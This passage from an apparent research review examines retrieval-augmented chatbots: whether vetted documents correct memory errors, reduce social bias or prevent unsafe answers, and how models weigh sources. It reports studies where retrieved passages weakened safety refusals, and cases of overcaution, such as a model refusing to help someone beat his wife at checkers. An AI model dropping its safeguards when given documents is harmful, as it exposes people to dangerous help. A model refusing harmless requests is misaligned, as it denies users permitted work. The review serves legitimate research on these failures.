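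A library with well-checked records should therefore probably prefer a method like DCRD, which favours the document in a conflict and otherwise leaves the model alone. Resistance training like TRACE's makes more sense for a system that reads the open web. But this calculation counts every mistake equally, and a library of drug doses might accept several needless warnings to avoid repeating one dangerous error.

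Even perfect vetting of the documents wouldn't make it safe for a model to always follow them over its memory, because the search can return an accurate passage about something else. When most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, CK-PLUG cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical questions from 62% to 55%.

### What would settle the dispute

The experiments so far suggest that how strongly a model holds to its memory can be adjusted. Changes to decoding or training moved results by ten points or more in several models, and changing a single attention head removed the advantage of familiar facts. But most of the tests set a false passage against a true memory, whereas a curated collection is meant to correct a false memory with a true passage.

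The right-passage test from Huang and colleagues comes closer. Qwen2.5-7B got about 68% of the questions wrong without a passage. The overall scores imply that ordinary retrieval corrected at least 62% of these errors, and TRACE at least 81%. However, the scores don't separate guesses from firmly learned errors, which are the ones in dispute.

A decisive experiment would start with questions that a large, current model confidently gets wrong in the same way, however the researchers word them. They would sort these errors by confidence, supply a correct document for each, and try every remedy. They would also test the model with false and irrelevant documents to make sure it hadn't just learned to copy.

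If some remedy corrected a model's most confident errors as often as its least confident ones, without making it copy bad passages more often, the persistence of errors would be something engineers could adjust. It would look more like a limit if a gap between those correction rates remained after every remedy and grew with model size or further post-training. Distillation with paired documents gives a small hint of such a gap, since it reduced evidence bypass, but bypass was still highest where the model's earlier preference was strongest.

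Researchers could run this experiment now on large models with downloadable weights. For most commercial chatbots, only the developers could run it, because every remedy except a prompt requires access to the weights or to all the word probabilities. So even if persistence can be adjusted, the library will usually depend on a developer to do it.

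## Do vetted documents reduce social bias?

It isn't obvious what a librarian could add to a collection to correct a social bias, such as a chatbot's tendency to rate the same job application lower under a different name. Experiments on whether documents help seem to disagree, but they used very different documents and measured bias in different ways. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) found that stereotyped documents made all 16 models tested more biased. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found that ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web made a model less biased. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reported that bias rose even with documents screened for it.

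### Questions with no right answer

Much of this research uses BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions in 11 categories of social bias, according to *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026). Some questions are ambiguous. For example, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman were late, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". A clear version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the right answer is the man.

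Zhang and colleagues measured bias with a Diff-Bias score. For ambiguous questions, it is

Diff-Bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

Suppose a model gets 1,000 ambiguous questions. It answers "unknown" to 850, picks the stereotyped person in 100 and picks the other person in 50. Its score is (100 − 50)/1,000, or 5%, which the paper writes as 5. A negative score means the model leans against the stereotype. Zero means it has no overall lean, but a model that picked each person 500 times would score zero even though it got every question wrong.

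The same score can be written as a product:

Diff-Bias = share of questions answered × lean among those answers

Here "answered" means that the model named somebody. In the example, it did so for 15% of the questions, and its lean was 100/150 − 50/150, or one-third, which again gives 5%. If it named somebody for 450 questions with the same two-to-one lean, the score would triple to 15%. A model can therefore look more biased just because it has become less cautious. (BBQ's original bias score, as *MASCRDM* (2026) defines it, gives the same number for ambiguous questions.)

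For clear questions, Diff-Bias is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer goes against it. A model with accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 5.

### What stereotyped sentences do

Zhang and colleagues collected 64,142 one-sentence documents from nine datasets. The sentences came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". This let them give a model only stereotypes, only the reversed versions, or a mixture. The model saw ten sentences with each question. Here are the gender scores of five models on ambiguous questions:

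| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped sentences raised the scores of all 16 models, by 8.4 points on average. For ten of them, the rise was large enough that the margins of error before and after didn't overlap. Scores rose even for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had almost no gender bias on its own, and for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

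Anti-stereotyped sentences lowered the score in 13 models. The paper describes a fall in every model, but its figures show small rises in o4-mini and two versions of Qwen. The evidence is also weaker here, since only four of the falls were outside the margins of error.

Some scores fell too far. Three went from positive to negative, and three that were already negative went lower. Mistral's score moved from −2.8 to −10.5, almost four times as far from zero, although the margins of error overlap. Mixing the two kinds of sentence in equal numbers didn't reliably cancel out their effects either, as it raised the score in eight models and lowered it in eight.

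Stereotyped sentences usually had less effect on clear questions, raising the average score by 4.0 points, about half as much as on ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with its score on clear questions rising from −9.3 to 7.1.

These results are a good reason to keep bigoted sentences out of a collection. But they don't show what a good collection would do, because neither "men don't know how to drive" nor the sentence about women would belong in one.

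### Ordinary text and a lower score

Parihar and Cheng used more realistic documents. They split Wikipedia articles and a sample of cleaned web text into passages of about 250 words, and gave five passages with each question to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model then had to fill a blank with one of two words. In "The chess player was BLANK", for example, the dataset treats "Asian" as the stereotype and "Hispanic" as the anti-stereotype. The score for a sentence is

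score = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word))

If these scores are natural logarithms, 2.72 means the model gives the stereotyped word about 15 times the probability of the other word, and 2.33 means about 10 times.

| Documents | Direct answer | Answer after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Web text | 2.31 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, bias fell in nine of ten categories, but socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to about 2.5 with either source. Bias also fell on two tests in which the model wrote freely.

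For a library deciding whether to pay for vetting, the most important comparison is between Wikipedia and the web sample. Wikipedia's editors check and correct its articles, while the web sample had only been cleaned automatically, yet the two did equally well on the main test. Wikipedia did better on one of the free-writing tests and the web sample did better on the other. Adding text lowered the scores, but there is no sign that vetting was the reason. Parihar and Cheng think the variety and amount of outside text mattered more than its quality.

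The improvement may also be partly an effect of how bias is scored. The formula counts zero whenever the model prefers the anti-stereotyped word, however strongly. Suppose a model leans towards the stereotype by 4 on one sentence and away from it by 4 on another. Its average score is 2, although it has no overall lean. If five loosely relevant passages make it less sure of everything, both leans might shrink to 3, and the average would fall to 1.5 even though the model still chooses the same words.

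Step-by-step reasoning could have the opposite effect. Arguing for either word probably makes the model favor it more strongly. If both leans grew to 5, the score would rise to 2.5. Parihar and Cheng prefer a different explanation, that writing out reasons leads the model to justify stereotypes. Their prompt may have encouraged this by requiring the model to choose one of the words and cite documents in support, even when none were useful. Counting how often the model favored each word would help distinguish these explanations.

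The fall in bias may not occur in other models. When Parihar and Cheng repeated the blank-filling test with Mistral-7B, the score for age fell, but the scores for gender, nationality and disability rose. Both models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

### Why screened documents raised bias

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models. They varied the share of biased documents in the collection from 0% to 100% and found that 20% was enough to produce biased answers. More surprisingly, even with every biased document removed, bias was higher than with no retrieval in most BBQ categories. For the two GPT models, bias consistently rose for age, gender and socioeconomic status.

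The models also became less likely to answer "unknown". Hu and colleagues concluded that this happened because the retrieved text made the models more confident.

How the team made the documents probably explains much of this. They joined each of BBQ's clear questions to its correct answer, so one document might describe a meeting at which the man took the notes. That document isn't prejudiced, but every document made this way names somebody, and none describes a case in which nobody can tell who it was. A model that reads several of them and then gets an ambiguous question about another meeting may follow the pattern and name somebody too. Under the second Diff-Bias formula, that alone would raise the score.

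All four models also became less fair at predicting whether a student's reading score was high or low. The explanation above doesn't cover this result, because the task had no "unknown" option. Records of real students may reflect an actual difference between girls' and boys' average scores, which the models then applied to individuals. If so, accurate records led to unfair predictions, and screening each record for prejudice wouldn't have helped.

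Screening for one kind of bias at a time may not work. GPT-4o became less fair about race when the collection contained biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation, even though the documents about race were fair. GPT-4o mini didn't show the same pattern, and with about 100 samples per category, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The study also shows why a bias score should be read alongside an accuracy score. The Llama models looked fairer than the GPT models on BBQ, but they got fewer than half the questions right. They were probably guessing, and random guesses don't favour any social group.

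### A collection written to counter stereotypes

In *CatRAG*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) built the collection closest to what a library might assemble for this purpose. It is a small set of general statements, such as "Women and men work across a wide range of professions". They recorded the sources, balanced the statements across groups and topics, screened out toxic text, and left out direct answers to the test questions.

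On 1,000 BBQ gender questions, retrieval from this collection cut the bias of a Llama model from 0.63 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 means every answer is stereotyped. Accuracy rose from 48.9% to 65.3%. This is the best evidence that a carefully made collection can reduce social bias, but the model had only a billion weights and started out extremely biased. The prompt also told it to answer "Not enough information" when the evidence was insufficient, which may account for some of the improvement.

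Changing the model worked better than adding documents. Ranjan and colleagues altered the model's numbers for each word so that words like "man" and "woman" became harder to tell apart while "doctor" and "nurse" stayed distinct. This cut bias to 0.15 without any documents, and adding documents as well cut it to 0.01. That fits the second view, that training still shapes the answer.

The collection also includes the statement "A substantial fraction of nurses are men." Its accuracy depends on the country and on what counts as substantial. If curators choose sentences for their effect on the model, they may stop checking whether the sentences are true, and that checking is the main reason to trust a curated collection.

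### Bias in the search step

Even if each document is accurate and fair, the search determines which ones the model sees. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues tested this in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), using questions that have two good answers. One was "Who is a person whose work as a PHILOSOPHER had impact?", with Plato and Susanne Langer as the options. The documents were Wikipedia biographies. The score ran from −1 (every choice was a man) to 1 (every choice was a woman).

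The collection scored −0.49, meaning about three-quarters of the biographies were of men. The search increased the imbalance, with its top results scoring −0.8, or 90% men. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly balanced on its own, at −0.07, but adding one retrieved biography moved its score to −0.8, so it chose men nine times out of ten even though the documents were accurate.

Retrieval also made the models refuse less often, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Mistral-7B refused all the questions without documents but only 0.9% of them when given one biography, and it then scored −0.78.

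The share of biased documents that a search returns is a poor predictor of how biased the answers are. Zhang and colleagues compared three search methods on their mixed collection. Keyword search returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences, 46%, but GPT-3.5 had its highest Diff-Bias score, 17.4, when using it. With another method, the share was 59% and the score was 9.8.

Search can also treat people differently depending on how they write. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers on 112,165 replies from doctors to health questions. They used software to rewrite patients' questions with features of African American Language, without changing the content, and checked how high each retriever ranked the doctor's original reply. They scored this by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and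 so on.

All six retrievers ranked the reply lower for the rewritten questions, with average drops of 0.02 to 0.05. These drops probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the rewriting added some errors of its own. The gap was usually larger between questions that real patients had written in the two varieties, but those questions also differed in subject. Translating the questions into mainstream English before searching didn't close the gap.

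The same retrievers slightly favoured news articles that matched the political lean of a question. In the controlled test, the balance between left- and right-leaning articles in the top ten shifted by less than half an article on average.

The health result matters more for a library because better documents can't fix it. Two patients could ask the same question of the same vetted collection, and one would be less likely to get an answer.

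### Offsetting the bias

One remedy is to bias the search in the opposite direction. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, found that a simple equation describes the bias of a whole system fairly well:

bias of answers = s × bias of retrieved documents + bias of the model + error

The number s measures how strongly the documents sway the model. Suppose s is 0.8 and the model's own gender bias is −0.4. If the search returns equal numbers of men and women, the answers will still have a bias of about −0.4, so on this account balanced documents don't produce unbiased answers unless the model is already unbiased. To bring the bias to zero, the retrieved documents need a bias of 0.5, which means three-quarters of them must be about women.

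Kim and colleagues trained 120 versions of an embedder, the small model behind a vector search. An embedder with 109 million weights was enough to offset the gender bias of a Llama model with 405 billion. For gender, it still found relevant documents about as well as before. But the offset has to suit the model. On political questions, the best value was 0.04 for the largest Llama and 0.40 for the smallest. A library that changed its chatbot might therefore have to adjust its search again.

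Zhao and colleagues change which of the top 20 documents the model sees, and in what order, without changing the embedder. They first measure how much a document in each position affects the model, then choose the most relevant documents whose predicted effect keeps the bias within 0.1 of zero. They tested this on gender bias with four models and with two, three or five documents per question. The measured bias met the target in nine of the 12 cases. With two documents, Llama's bias went from −0.80 to 0.02.

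Selecting documents this way made them somewhat less relevant. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 the least, the chosen documents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. The loss was larger for gender than for political bias because there were fewer biographies of women to choose from, a shortage that better collecting could reduce.

An even split makes sense in these tests only because both answers are right. Zhao and colleagues point out that it isn't a general standard. If somebody asks who leased out the valley in 1907, the answer is Hale, and a search that moved a woman's biography to the top would be worse. Readers would also find a hidden adjustment to the search harder to question than a list of documents, so a library that made such an adjustment would need to publish it.

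Other remedies are applied after the search and are meant to protect the model from biased text. Zhang and colleagues used a two-stage prompt that first hides the groups' identities and then tells the model to ignore stereotypes. Without documents, the prompt cut one Qwen model's Diff-Bias from 10.0 to 0.7. With stereotyped documents, it cut the score only from 24.0 to 23.0. Another Qwen model got much worse, going from 4.6 to 16.8. Preference training against gender bias lowered the first model's score only slightly, from 24.0 to 21.7.

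Having another model summarize the documents in neutral language worked better. It lowered the scores of all four models tested, with GPT-3.5 falling from 14.5 to 6.4. Hu and colleagues also found that summaries were the most effective of the search adjustments they tried. But a summary that removes a stereotype also removes the evidence that somebody wrote it, so the historian studying old pamphlets would get another unfaithful summary.

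### Reconciling the results

| Study | Retrieved text | Could the model decline? | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single sentences with a stereotype or its reverse | Yes | Rose with stereotypes, usually fell with the reverse |
| Hu and colleagues | Definite answers to similar questions | Yes | Rose in most categories |
| Parihar and Cheng | Long passages of general text | No | Fell for Llama, mixed for Mistral |
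| Ranjan and colleagues | Balanced statements about groups | Yes, and the prompt encouraged it | Fell |

The type of document explains most of the disagreement. Sentences that attack women and sentences that attack men push a model in opposite directions, and a long passage about something else may only dilute the question. The results also depend on whether the model could decline to answer. Hu and colleagues' result depends largely on models no longer answering "unknown", which couldn't happen in Parihar and Cheng's blank-filling test because it never offered that option.

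The size of the effect also depends on how ambiguous the questions are. Most of the effect Zhang and colleagues found appears on questions that give the model no information to base an answer on. Finally, models differ a lot even when everything else is the same, as the opposite results for Llama and Mistral show.

On this evidence, vetting is worth doing to keep biased text from making a model more biased. The evidence that vetted text reduces the bias a model already has is weak. It comes mainly from one very small model using a collection written for the purpose, and the only direct comparison of checked and unchecked text found no advantage for the checked text.

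### An experiment that would decide

A better test would ask several large, current models the same questions under five conditions: with no added text, unrelated passages, unvetted web pages on the topic, vetted pages on the topic, and statements written to counter the stereotype. All the passages would be the same length. The questions would have to be new, because BBQ has been public for years and models may have seen it in training.

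Each question should come both with and without an "unknown" option. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) has already removed the option from ambiguous BBQ questions for models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which exposes a lean that is hidden when a model declines to answer. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) added "Unknown" to StereoSet, one of the datasets that Parihar and Cheng used. Researchers using both versions would separately report how often a model names somebody and which way it leans when it does. They would also run each model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

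If unrelated passages lowered bias as much as vetted ones, the added text would only be weakening the question's influence on the answer. If vetted pages lowered bias more than unvetted pages on the same topic, that would support curation. If the number of "unknown" answers changed but the lean stayed the same, the documents would be changing how cautious the model is without reducing its bias.

The experiment should also include the job applications. Researchers could give a model pairs of applications identical except for the name, along with the employer's vetted hiring guidance, and compare the ratings. A model might learn from its documents to answer "unknown" about the secretary and still mark down the same applicant. If the guidance closed the gap in ratings and general text of the same length didn't, the case for vetted documents would be much stronger.

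## Do vetted documents prevent unsafe answers?

When a chatbot gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, the instructions may be accurate, so a librarian can't fix the problem by correcting a record. Developers try to prevent such answers with safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

In the main test of whether vetted documents prevent unsafe answers, most of the models gave unsafe answers more often with Wikipedia passages in the prompt than without them. The passages might seem likely to help, because a model that answers from harmless documents should have nothing harmful to repeat.

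### Eleven models and Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice, and the models were supposed to refuse them all. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

Each model answered the questions first without documents, then with five paragraphs that a keyword search had found in Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Letting the models add their own knowledge made almost no difference. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (roughly 17) without documents and 9.2% (roughly 510) with them. Its unsafe answers fell into seven of the 16 categories without documents and all 16 with them.

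The obvious suspect is Wikipedia, which has accurate articles on dangerous subjects. An and colleagues therefore had two models judge the paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges flagged the same paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones, which accounts for the total:

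0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About 82% of the unsafe answers therefore came from safe sets. If a curator removed every flagged paragraph, the rate might fall to about 7.9%, still more than 20 times the rate without documents.

The judges probably missed some unsafe paragraphs, since both had to agree before a paragraph counted as unsafe. For these misses alone to explain the 7.9%, nearly a quarter of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe, assuming those sets did as much harm as the flagged ones. That seems unlikely, because An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the labelling worked well.

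Here are the rates of unsafe answers for seven of the models. The last column uses the same calculation as above.

| Model | No documents | Safe set | Unsafe set | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |
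| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

### The models that barely changed

Zephyr, Gemma and Claude changed little, for different reasons. Zephyr's developers had removed its safety alignment, so it had little caution to lose.

Gemma looked safe mainly because it was bad at using documents. An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions, each with paragraphs that contained the answer. Gemma got only 42.5% right and declined to answer 22.2%, often because it misclassified the paragraphs as unhelpful.

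Claude got 77.8% of the harmless questions right, more than any other model, and declined only 3.8%, so its low rate of unsafe answers can't be due to failing to read the documents. Its results are the study's best evidence that a model can use documents well and remain safe, although its rate of unsafe answers roughly tripled from a very low base.

### Why safe documents might do harm

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe paragraphs. In some, the model had used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In others, it had added material from memory, despite the instruction to use only the paragraphs.

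They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to the task of summarizing documents. Models learn to refuse when someone asks a harmful question directly. A RAG prompt asks for something that looks different, an answer put together from sources, and relevant sources may make the subject seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on whatever it knows in order to be helpful. (In the bias tests, documents also made models less willing to answer "unknown".)

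This explanation fits the finding that a single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs made it worse, but An and colleagues didn't test it directly. If summarizing were enough to remove the model's caution, unrelated paragraphs should do as much harm as relevant ones.

### RAG-Safety-Bench

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this by choosing the documents themselves instead of leaving the choice to a search. They asked five open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

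- no documents
- documents that included the harmful answer
- documents on the same subject, without the answer
- random documents on harmless subjects

Three safety models judged the responses, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. The results confirm some of the earlier findings but not all:

| Finding by An and colleagues | Result in *RAG-Safety-Bench* |
|---|---|
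| Documents containing a harmful answer lead to more unsafe answers | Confirmed in all five models |
| A model that is safe without documents may be unsafe with them | Confirmed |
| The safest models without documents are also the safest with them | Partly confirmed: Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 stayed safest, but Qwen2.5 went from third safest to least safe |
| Safe documents on the subject lead to more unsafe answers | Clear in Qwen2.5, slight in Phi-4, absent in the other three |

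Random documents produced the safest responses in every model, so neither a longer prompt nor the task of summarizing is enough to make a model unsafe. However, the models often declined to answer because the random documents didn't contain the answer, which doesn't show that they would decline if the documents did contain it.

The two studies may disagree about safe documents because they asked different questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to write harmful content and asked only for information that Wikipedia contains. Harmless background can help a model write something harmful, but it doesn't supply a missing fact. The studies also used different models, Llama 3 in one and Llama 3.1 in the other.

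Small differences between conditions may not mean much, because the judges disagreed about what counts as unsafe. One flagged 14.1% of all responses, another 16.9% and the third 19.6%. The broad trends were similar for all three judges.

When the documents included the answer to a harmful question, Ministral's accuracy rose from 26.0% to 90.7%, and Llama's from 6.4% to 41.3%. Retrieval makes harmful answers more accurate, just as it does harmless ones. All the documents came from Wikipedia, and many would probably pass a check for accuracy, so a library would have to check for danger separately. It might reasonably keep a dangerous but accurate article, since chemists and historians need it too.

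Choosing documents that warn against a harmful act may not help either. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, scored the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. In eight open models, web pages that opposed the harmful behaviour raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, while pages about other subjects didn't raise it. Scores for six commercial models shifted in the same direction, but three of them, including a Claude model's, shifted by less than 0.1. Pages that opposed a behaviour still raised harmfulness less than pages that supported it.

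### Refusing harmless questions

Documents can also make a model too cautious. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models harmless questions and mixed harmful passages into the retrieved text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. An older version of Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, especially on questions about chemistry.

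A library can't easily avoid this by removing harmful documents, because some of them belong in its collection. For example, a historian might ask a harmless question about public health, and the search might return an old pamphlet full of dangerous medical advice. The model could then refuse to answer, or change the pamphlet's claims without saying so.

Maskey and colleagues reduced the refusals by shifting the model's internal state, as it wrote, toward states in which it had answered harmless questions. Llama's refusal rate fell to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. Like the adjustments to attention heads, this requires access to the model's internals.

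### Rules of conduct as reference text

Besides documents about the world, a curator can give a model written rules about how to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that one version ranked OpenAI's rules first, then a developer's instructions, then a user's.

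An operator can put rules like these in the system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation. A developer can also train the model to follow them without having them in the prompt. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *PolicyAlign*, using the same safety policy and three small models.

To train the policy into the small model, they first had a stronger model write requests that would violate the policy. They then trained one copy of the small model to imitate another copy that had the policy in its prompt, a method called distillation. Eventually the first copy behaved much as if it had the policy in its prompt too.

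The table shows the average rate of unsafe responses on four tests, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that each model answered in full.

| Model and policy | Unsafe responses | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no policy | 19.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, policy in prompt | 8.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, policy trained in | 4.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no policy | 31.5% | 94.4% |
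| Qwen2.5 7B, policy in prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, policy trained in | 7.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no policy | 23.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, policy in prompt | 7.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, policy trained in | 3.0% | 90.4% |

Putting the policy in the prompt reduced unsafe responses by 39% to 69%. For openly harmful requests, it worked nearly as well as training, and fewer than 1% of the responses were unsafe. Training did better mainly on requests with a disguised purpose.

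The prompt also made the models refuse many more harmless questions, but training can cause this problem too. When the researchers instead trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on example answers, it answered only 81.6% of the harmless questions, fewer than with the policy in its prompt. Its average score on tests of general ability fell from 43.8% to 38.0%, while the score stayed about the same or rose slightly with the other two methods. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, from 2025, found that more training on guidelines improves safety but eventually leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

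A prompt is still more practical for a library, because staff can edit a rule as easily as a record and test the new wording on a rented chatbot within minutes.

### When a list of rules backfires

Rules in the prompt don't always make a model safer. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a long set of rules covering twelve kinds of hazard and told them to cite the relevant ones before answering. On one set of disguised harmful requests, compliance fell from 84% to 56% for Deepthought-8B, a model built to reason step by step, but rose from 44% to 78% for Llama-3-8B. All three models tested became less helpful with harmless questions.

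A short rule with worked cases did better than the long list. Deepthought's rate fell further, to 48%, but Llama's was still 72%, far higher than with no rules. Jin and colleagues think that a long list makes models focus on the dangers it names and miss the others. Training worked better for Llama, whose rate fell from 44% to 38% after training on examples that reasoned from the rules, and to 30% with examples that reasoned from cases.

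Applying a rule takes more than reading it. *SafePyramid* (2026) divides the task into understanding single rules, working out how rules depend on each other, and adapting to an unfamiliar set of rules. Its tests also include distractor rules, which superficially resemble the conversation but don't apply to it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, describe a model misapplying a safety rule. A user asked how to beat his wife at checkers, and the model, which had been trained on safety rules, treated the question as possible harassment and refused to help.

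### Looking rules up

Wang and colleagues also tried something close to a curated collection. They wrote 107 safety rules in 21 categories, kept them in a separate document, and let the model decide when to consult it. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Short reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
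| Looking up rules, without training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Training on reasoning that cites rules (STAR-1) | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| Looking up rules, with training | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Access to the rules alone made the model much safer, but it then refused over four times as many harmless requests. Training it to look up the rules and apply them nearly eliminated unsafe responses and brought refusals of harmless requests back down.

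These figures probably slightly overstate the benefit of training. The program that judged the test responses had also supplied rewards during training, and the harmless training requests came from the same benchmark as the hardest of the five refusal tests. Without that test, the average refusal rate is 2.6% with no rules, 10.5% with untrained lookup and 4.1% with trained lookup. Most of the improvement remains, but the trained model still refuses somewhat more than the original. Its average score on general reasoning tests was also about 2.5 points lower than with untrained lookup.

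The combination is appealing for a library because people can still edit the rules in a document, while training teaches the model to use them. But the trained model might have memorized the rules. A version of the counterfactual test could check for this by changing a rule without retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### What training leaves behind

Training rules into a model doesn't fully remove its old behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a method in which a stronger model reads a safety policy and writes out its reasoning and response. A weaker model is then trained on that text with the policy removed.

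Researchers asked the trained models each harmful question eight times. Many of the questions that got an unsafe response on one attempt got safe responses on more than half of the attempts. When the models responded unsafely, their internal states also tended to be closer to those of the model before training, which suggests that training had not removed the old behaviour.

The rate of unsafe responses fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests when the system chose the response whose internal state was least like the old model's. But this also lowered scores on general tests by about 8% and 11%, and writing eight responses to every question takes a lot of computation.

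### Why instructions can work where facts don't

For a model to give an unsafe answer, it has to be willing to answer and have something harmful to say. As a formula:

P(unsafe answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is unsafe, given that it answers)

A factual document mostly affects what information the model can give. An article about a dangerous chemical describes its properties and history, but not whom the model should help. If the article also makes the question look like ordinary research, the model may become more likely to answer as well as better able to. A rule of conduct affects whether the model answers, and it can also specify what to leave out.

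Rules work partly because developers train models to obey instructions, especially those in the system prompt. A model normally receives a retrieved article as reference material, so even a clear warning in it may not affect the model as an instruction would. The effect of a rule therefore depends on training, which would help explain why the same list made one model safer and another less safe.

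A general rule doesn't cancel the effect of the documents either. Nawal and colleagues gave their open models a standard safety prompt throughout, and relevant pages still made the responses more harmful. A more specific rule, such as telling the model to judge the request before reading the passages, might work better. The studies of written policies mostly tested requests without factual documents, so they don't show how well their rules would work in a library's chatbot.

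A library that rents its chatbot could also have a separate model assess each request first. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) used such an assessment either to block the request or to add a risk report to the prompt. This reduced unsafe responses without changing the chatbot's weights.

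## Can a model tell a reliable document from an unreliable one?

A vetted collection still contains mistakes, and some of its documents disagree. Many systems also search the open web. For example, if the library's record dates Kalai's dissertation to 2005 because of a typo, and a web page gives 2001, the search may return both. The model then has to choose between them or report the disagreement.

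Methods that make a model follow documents over its memory don't help here, because both dates come from documents.

### What models found convincing in 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each trial, the model had to answer using only two real web passages, one supporting yes and one supporting no. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

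The researchers then edited the passages. The win rate stayed about the same or fell when they added scientific references or made the tone more neutral. It rose substantially when they added an opening sentence saying the text was about the question. For every model except GPT-4, passages that closely matched the question also tended to win more often.

A search already ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a model like this then applies the same criterion again. In the invented example of the colonial district office, both the search and the model would probably rank Hale's report above the villagers' petition.

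Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often had little idea who had written a passage.

### Ranking invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 models with downloadable weights respond to conflicting information when the sources are named. They used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and things, and the tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. The sources were also invented (one newspaper was the *Melvidra News Press*), so the models couldn't draw on anything they had learned about real ones.

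For each pair, the researchers calculated

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

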